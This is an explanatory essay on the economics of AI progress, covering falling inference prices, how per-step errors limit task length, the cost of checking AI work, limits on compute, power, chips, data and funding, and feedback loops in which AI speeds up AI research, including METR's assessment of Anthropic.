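The price of a given level of performance falls much faster than average when that level is new. The rate is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new level until rivals catch up. The later rate is close to the fourfold rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate from chips and software alone. Because the decline slows, dividing today's price by 13 for each of the next ten years would probably overstate the fall.

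Gundlach and colleagues used a different method. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *β*₂*t*

where *s* is the model's score and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. They mainly used models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on mathematics problems. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but with so few models that the price might not have fallen at all.

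Prices for models that anyone can download help show why prices fell, because many companies sell access to the same model and none can add much of a mark-up. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold of that, which leaves roughly threefold for better methods.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how this can happen even as computing gets cheaper. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much. When they held the cost of running the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. Ord's worry about lavish spending therefore fits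 the GPQA Diamond results much better than the others.

Broader price indices fall more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 listed prices to a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but it did not fall in the last six months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to models that more people use, and finds a fall of 71 per cent a year.

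| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a score, among the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token at constant capability, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold |

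The estimates differ largely because they describe different buyers. A buyer who needs a fixed level of capability, and switches whenever a cheaper model reaches it, saves at roughly the rate in the top row. One who stays with the same model saves almost nothing, because developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Most buyers seem to use the savings mainly to move to better models, since the average price they paid per token fell only 17 per cent a year.

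Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in price. Epoch AI concedes that distilled models do unusually well on them and can be brittle elsewhere. Zhu found signs that six benchmarks had leaked into training data. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it roughly halved the estimated fall in price under two of three statistical treatments. Zhu could not establish that the price of a *completed* task had fallen at all, although his data on tasks were too limited to contradict the 13-fold figure. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argued that prices may also have fallen faster than costs, because AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money.

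Even if costs fell much more slowly, existing capabilities would spread widely. The best models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

### Why a small gain can matter greatly

*The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it naive to read METR's graph as if a two-hour task were worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task. On that reading, doubling the time horizon would justify at most doubling the cost. The relationship between accuracy and task length is one reason to expect the benefit to grow less evenly.

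Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% task length:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
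| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the tasks it can complete ten times longer, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to stall while its economic value is still rising.

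The formula makes the last fraction of a percentage point valuable, but it does not reduce the compute needed to gain it. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length means halving the errors. If errors on tasks followed Kaplan's law for loss, every doubling would take a million times the compute. But GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by late 2025 the best models could do tasks that take a few hours. That is more than a thousandfold increase, or at least ten doublings, which would have needed an impossible 10^60 times the compute. Errors on real tasks have evidently fallen far faster than loss, which is the best answer to *The Scaling Paradox*.

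### Do errors strike independently?

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models perform over many steps, using a simple task that required little planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. By the formula, which assumes constant accuracy per step, a 50% length of 15 steps corresponds to only about 95.5 per cent accuracy per step, so the models were getting worse as they went along. Larger models lasted considerably longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family.

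The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. The more mistakes they planted, the further accuracy fell. A model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

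Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are now old, and adding up numbers is very different from running a project, but the experiment shows that the independence assumption can fail badly for one kind of model and much less for another.

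Ord proposed a version of the same idea for METR's tasks. In his half-life model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If *h* is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). An agent with a five-hour horizon completes 25 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 6 per cent of 20-hour tasks. METR's formula, with the same horizon and a *β* of 0.6, gives 35 and 23 per cent. The two models roughly agree near the horizon, where most of the data lie, but diverge on long tasks.

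Repeated attempts at the same task are a sharper test of whether failure strikes at random. If it did, an agent that failed a task would often succeed on another try, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it usually fails again. Longer tasks may instead be more likely to contain a step the model cannot do. Suppose one step in 100 is of a kind the model always fails. A task of 69 steps then has an even chance of containing no such step, and the success rate falls with task length exactly as in the half-life model, but retrying a failed task achieves nothing. However, a manager who learns which jobs the model cannot do can stop assigning them.

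*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life with the cost of inference. An agent with half-life *h* needs an average of 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts to complete a task of length *t*, so the cost of a finished task rises exponentially with its length, while a person's wages rise in proportion to it. If a person costs *w* an hour and the agent *c*, the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*). With the person at $120 an hour and the agent at $12, the limit is 3.3 half-lives. Cutting the agent's price tenfold adds another 3.3 half-lives, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit.

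If prices fall as fast as Roodman and Bye found, the boundary would move by 3.7 half-lives a year, whereas the post concludes that cheaper computing can barely move it. The weaker part of the calculation is its reliance on retries. A task of 3.3 half-lives succeeds one time in ten, so somebody has to keep restarting it and recognise a good result. If the failures are systematic, retrying may never work. Dividing the work into short pieces and checking each one avoids the exponential growth in cost, provided that checking is cheap.

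### The cost of checking

Whether an unreliable tool is worth anything often depends on checking its work. Suppose a bookkeeping job costs $60 when an accountant does it and almost nothing when an AI does it. Checking the AI's version costs $40 and catches every mistake, and the accountant then redoes any job the AI got wrong. A mistake that nobody catches costs the business $5,000.

| AI's success rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Best saving on $60 |
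|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $70 | $2,500 | None |
| 80% | $52 | $1,000 | $8 |
| 90% | $46 | $500 | $14 |
| 99% | $41 | $50 | $19 |
| 99.9% | $40 | $5 | $55 |
| 99.99% | $40 | $0.50 | $59.50 |

Below a success rate of two-thirds, using the AI costs more than it saves. From there to 99 per cent, the saving rises slowly to $19, because the accountant still has to read everything. Just above 99 per cent it becomes cheaper to stop checking, and by 99.9 per cent the saving has nearly tripled. A business may therefore gain little from three generations of better models and a lot from the fourth.

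Time horizons at 50 per cent give little idea of when AI will cross such a threshold. In the half-life model, succeeding on 99.9 per cent of one-hour jobs requires a 50 per cent horizon of 693 hours, or about four months of full-time work. METR's formula with a *β* of 0.6 requires about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half. Nobody has tested either prediction at success rates so far above 50 per cent, and METR's tasks could not show which is right, because one faulty task in a set of 228 produces an error rate of 0.4 per cent, four times the 0.1 per cent that would have to be measured.

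The threshold depends on how much it costs to check the work. A programmer with a good automatic test, or a mathematician with a program that verifies proofs, can check a result for almost nothing. If the accountant's check were free, an AI that succeeds half the time would save $30 a job, but with the $40 check it loses $10 a job.

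## Whether compute, power and data can keep growing

New AI capabilities have come mostly from bigger training runs, although existing ones get cheaper mainly through better methods and chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while improvements in method shared by all developers made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

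Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives current growth rates for the main inputs. The rate for algorithmic efficiency is a best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
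| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 10-fold | 3.6 months |

Higher spending (a factor of 3.5) and better chips (a factor of 1.49) multiply to 5.2, so together they explain the growth in training compute. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings in compute.

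The compute used to train a single model cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. In 2025 one frontier training run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and by about the end of 2030 a single run would need every AI chip in the world.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's. For the industry's compute to quadruple each year, its capital expenditure would have to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1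 trillion in 2027.

None of this rules out fast growth until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, found no clear obstacle before then and projected models trained with 1,000 times the compute of the largest when it was published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the figure at 3,000. A small difference in annual growth would produce that gap, since compute that grows fourfold a year increases 1,024 times in five years, and at fivefold a year it increases 3,125 times.

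### Electricity and grid connections

The power used by the largest training run has grown 2.1-fold a year, more slowly than its compute, because newer chips do more work per watt and runs have become longer. According to *AI in 2030*, the largest runs already used more than 100 megawatts in 2025 and would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Only the largest power plants produce that much. Yet all AI data centres would use only about 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity, or 2.4 per cent if their consumption doubled every year. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place, but developers can split a run between several sites, or build their own gas plants or solar farms with batteries.

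AI developers have so far found the power they need. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later, and the company expects to pass ten in 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Anthropic is spreading 1.43 gigawatts of new capacity over five sites, partly because land that already has permits and a large grid connection is scarce. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, which summarises the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, estimates that American power supply could grow by 20 gigawatts a year. Grid connections already limit where developers can build, but electricity probably won't limit how much they can build until about 2030. It could limit training runs that need several gigawatts each sooner.

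### Chips and memory

Chips are already in short supply. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, and it roughly tripled in 2025. Demand grew even faster. The hourly price of renting an AI processor rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

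Memory is the component in shortest supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. This memory made up 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Patel expects memory and processor production, rather than power, to be the main limits by 2030.

More spending cannot relieve the shortage quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. Developers would need new factories once a single company's stock of compute costs around $300 billion, so work on a factory to supply that purchase in 2030 or 2031 has to be under way now.

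Counting only arithmetic operations understates what new chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. This faster growth helps developers serve customers more than it helps them train larger models.

### Training data

Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year. *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. If the trend continues, a single training run could use all of it before 2030, perhaps before 2027. Images, video and sound might enlarge the stock tenfold, enough for another 2.3 years of growth at the same rate.

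Text written by models could last much longer than the supply of human-written text. DeepSeek gave its R1 model tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and the model produced trillions of tokens while practising on them. Generating and checking these attempts takes compute, so using them to make up for a shortage of human-written text increases demand for chips.

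It is less certain whether such practice teaches models anything new. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites signs that the practice mostly draws out abilities the model already had from reading human text. If so, running out of text around 2029 would matter a great deal. The tenfold yearly growth in time horizons through November 2026 makes a low limit on what such practice can achieve less likely, at least for work that a computer can check.

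### The length of a training run

Developers have also raised training compute by running their chips for longer. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Run length is limited because a developer who starts later can overtake a run already in progress by using better chips and methods.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and a run keeps the technology it starts with. Starting *T* years before the date gives more computing time but older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the result is proportional to

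*T* × e^(−*gT*)

which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that chips improve 1.35-fold. Then *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On trend, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

With the newer rates of tenfold and 1.49-fold, the same formula gives only 4.4 months. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had already settled at about two months, so developers may have stopped lengthening them. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold unless developers added chips faster, and they would then face the shortages of chips and power.

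### Money

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of roughly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

If a developer that spends $40 billion a year tripled its spending annually, it would be spending $120 billion a year after one year, $360 billion after two, $1.08 trillion after three and $3.2 trillion after four. If spending quadrupled each year instead, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years and four months. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of American GDP, and close to what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

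OpenAI paid about $16 billion in 2025 for capacity that averaged a little over one gigawatt. At that price, $1.08 trillion would rent more than 80 gigawatts. McKinsey projects that demand from all the world's data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information, so one developer spending that much would need over half of the total.

Before then, either the developer finds more money or chips, or the tripling stops. The developer's revenue could grow almost as fast as its spending, which would mean hundreds of billions of dollars a year from customers by 2029. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025, so such growth is conceivable, but few economies could absorb many more years of it. The developer could also outbid other users for existing chips, though only until it had most of them. The tripling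 will most likely stop. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the date at about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success, and estimates that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050.

Borrowing can postpone the financial limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds chips and data centres for Anthropic, under a programme the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders agreed partly because two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors charged 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the chip loan, which Broadcom guaranteed, and 8.5 per cent on a riskier part without a guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. For the next year or two,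 the Anthropic deals are better evidence than The Information's description of capital as already the main bottleneck. They are weaker evidence about 2029, because Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the chip loan alone and no supplier can give dozens of such guarantees.

Cautious investors could also slow growth well before funds run out. Epoch AI's work on lead times assumes that investors want to see returns from one round of building before they pay for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from 2030 to around 2035. The forecast started from OpenAI's compute stock growing 2.2-fold a year. Spending has since grown faster, so the predicted slowdown has not begun.

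### If compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizons. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers use more compute for experiments. Measuring growth in doublings per year, this gives

growth of horizon = *γ* × (growth of training compute + (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experiment compute)

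Here *γ* is the elasticity of the horizon to effective compute, *λ* measures how much experiments contribute, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the horizon, because progress in methods slows along with growth in hardware.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI models reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent success seven years later than without the slowdown. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

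As a check, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each use the same methods throughout. Every time compute was multiplied by a given amount, the horizon grew by roughly the same factor, across about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation. The gains shrank somewhat for the largest models, partly because every size of Llama was trained on the same amount of text.

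Their rule implies that horizons would grow much more slowly if compute growth fell. Horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, horizons would grow 3.7-fold a year and take more than six months to double. If spending stopped rising and only chips improved, horizons would grow 1.8-fold a year and take over 14 months to double.

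These figures assume that the relationship between compute and horizons stays fixed, but it has already changed once. Until 2024, both grew between threefold and fourfold a year. Horizons then began growing about tenfold a year, without a matching rise in compute growth.

### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning?

*METR Time Horizons* offers an explanation for the speed-up that would make it temporary. Developers used very little compute for reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could increase it many times over while barely adding to the total budget.

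Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a model, one of them for reinforcement learning. Multiplying that one unit by ten raises the total to 109, and a second tenfold increase raises it to 199. A third raises it to 1,099, and from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The essay predicted that developers would reach this stage in 2026 or 2027 and that doubling times would return to about seven months. Models would keep their gains, equal to roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

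The argument fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The essay's timing looks weaker, because METR's figure of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no return to the old pace so far, although the essay allowed until the end of 2027.

Another cause may have taken over as the first gain faded. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model might reflect an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR's October assessment of Anthropic ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's speed-up. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but thought that other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. An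 expansion of reinforcement learning could be one of them.

### Can better algorithms fill the gap?

If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, it adds more to effective compute than new hardware does, and it might continue to grow even without new hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks the most likely reason is better training data.

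But some of the apparent gains from better algorithms come from scale. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested, together with others from the literature, explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

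Much of the rest appeared only as models grew. The team compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as compute budgets rise, even without new inventions. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attributed 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe for balancing model size against training text.

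That extrapolation reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. Even so, it casts serious doubt on the idea that better algorithms could replace growth in compute. Researchers also need large computers to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small models and fail in large ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that there is a good chance automated researchers could get around such limits.

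AI progress may also have depended on compute partly because of what researchers chose to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers who expected their budgets to keep growing had good reason to seek methods that work well at large scale. With fixed budgets, they might instead learn to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

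Small models show how much more efficient training may become. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. Some gains of this kind come from distillation, though, in which a small model learns from a larger one that somebody has already paid to train.

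## AI systems that speed up AI research

If chips become scarce, progress will depend more on better methods, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research that finds them. Better methods produce more capable AI, which can help find further improvements. This loop could make up for slower growth in compute, or even keep speeding up progress by itself. It could also weaken, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

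### The feedback loop

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors analyse the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI it reads

yearly improvement in *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *β* is above zero because ideas get harder to find.

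With labour fixed, a 1 per cent rise in *A* changes the yearly improvement by 1 − *β* per cent. Because this is less than 1 per cent, the yearly improvement shrinks relative to *A*, and the percentage growth of *A* slows. Economists have found this elasticity, 1 − *β*, to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have kept growing steadily only by continually increasing their research effort.

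AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms raise AI's capability and more capable AI raises the rate of discovery. The strength of this path is the product of its two elasticities. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2 per cent, the path has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding a direct effect of, say, 0.3 gives a total of 0.7.

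Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, if

(1 − *β*) + (elasticity of discovery to capability × elasticity of capability to *A*) > 1

If the value is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long the doublings take if the first takes a year.

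| Total strength of the loops | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 28 months | 78 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months |

If the strength stayed at 1.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years and four months. Some limit would eventually reduce the strength, but AI could become vastly more efficient before then.

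The equation shows that full automation is not enough for an explosion, although Good assumed in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set one off. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers the case where AI does all the research. Research labour then equals the available compute multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so the total strength becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Ord adds that this version describes ever more copies of an equally clever AI. Because developers could also make the AI cleverer, he treats it as something of a lower bound.

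### Is the loop strong enough?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and the compute used for experiments and for running AI assistants. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. For the last factor they use Epoch AI's data, in which a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

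A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency therefore makes the next model 6.5 points better. For the following 2.7-fold gain to arrive just as quickly, research effort must also grow 2.7-fold. Without new staff or chips, all of that growth has to come from the better model, which means about 15 per cent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

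The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but might soon become so.

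Both numbers could easily be wrong by enough to reverse that conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9 per cent figure also assumes that compute for experiments grew in step with engineers' speed. If human and AI labour together account for about 55 per cent of research output, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 5 per cent for each point.

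### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic measured the pace of progress directly. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR relied on Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased models itself. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

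The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both give the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing in its assessment that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year matched its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

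The finding surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also explains why outsiders could have missed the change. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that capability jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace, but someone who looked only at released models could argue that it did.

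The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the analysis. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The best models also now pass most of the benchmarks' questions, which leaves less room to measure further gains. A real speed-up is therefore likely, but a doubling is much less certain, which is consistent with METR's own range of 1.3 to 3.

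METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. This is the most important claim for the feedback loop and the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted the key evidence, saying it could speed up other developers, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone would need to estimate the strength of the loop.

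Anthropic had been cautious in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. Its August risk report put the effect at "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

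Even if AI doubles the pace of research, the acceleration may not sustain itself. If AI made researchers several times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump and then slow again as ideas became harder to find. Progress can keep accelerating without other inputs only if AI's contribution grows fast enough to offset that increasing difficulty.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold boost

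Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much help. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through training compute and better algorithms. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so algorithms must supply the whole increase. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
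2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast with the same compute, labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the doubled pace takes a bigger and bigger boost. After several months of this, Cotra puts the boost at about tenfold.

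A tenfold speedup works as if each researcher did everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

In step 2, a modest uncertainty about the pace becomes a large uncertainty about labour. The next table uses Cotra's assumption of equal weights and the assumption that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute. The last column shows the results if a developer also has twice as much compute for experiments as it would have had on its earlier trend. The figures exclude the extra boost in step 3.

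| Pace of overall progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour boost needed | Labour boost with twice the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25-fold | 12.5-fold |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore compatible with a boost anywhere from less than threefold to 25-fold. Cotra says the true boost could be substantially more or less than tenfold.

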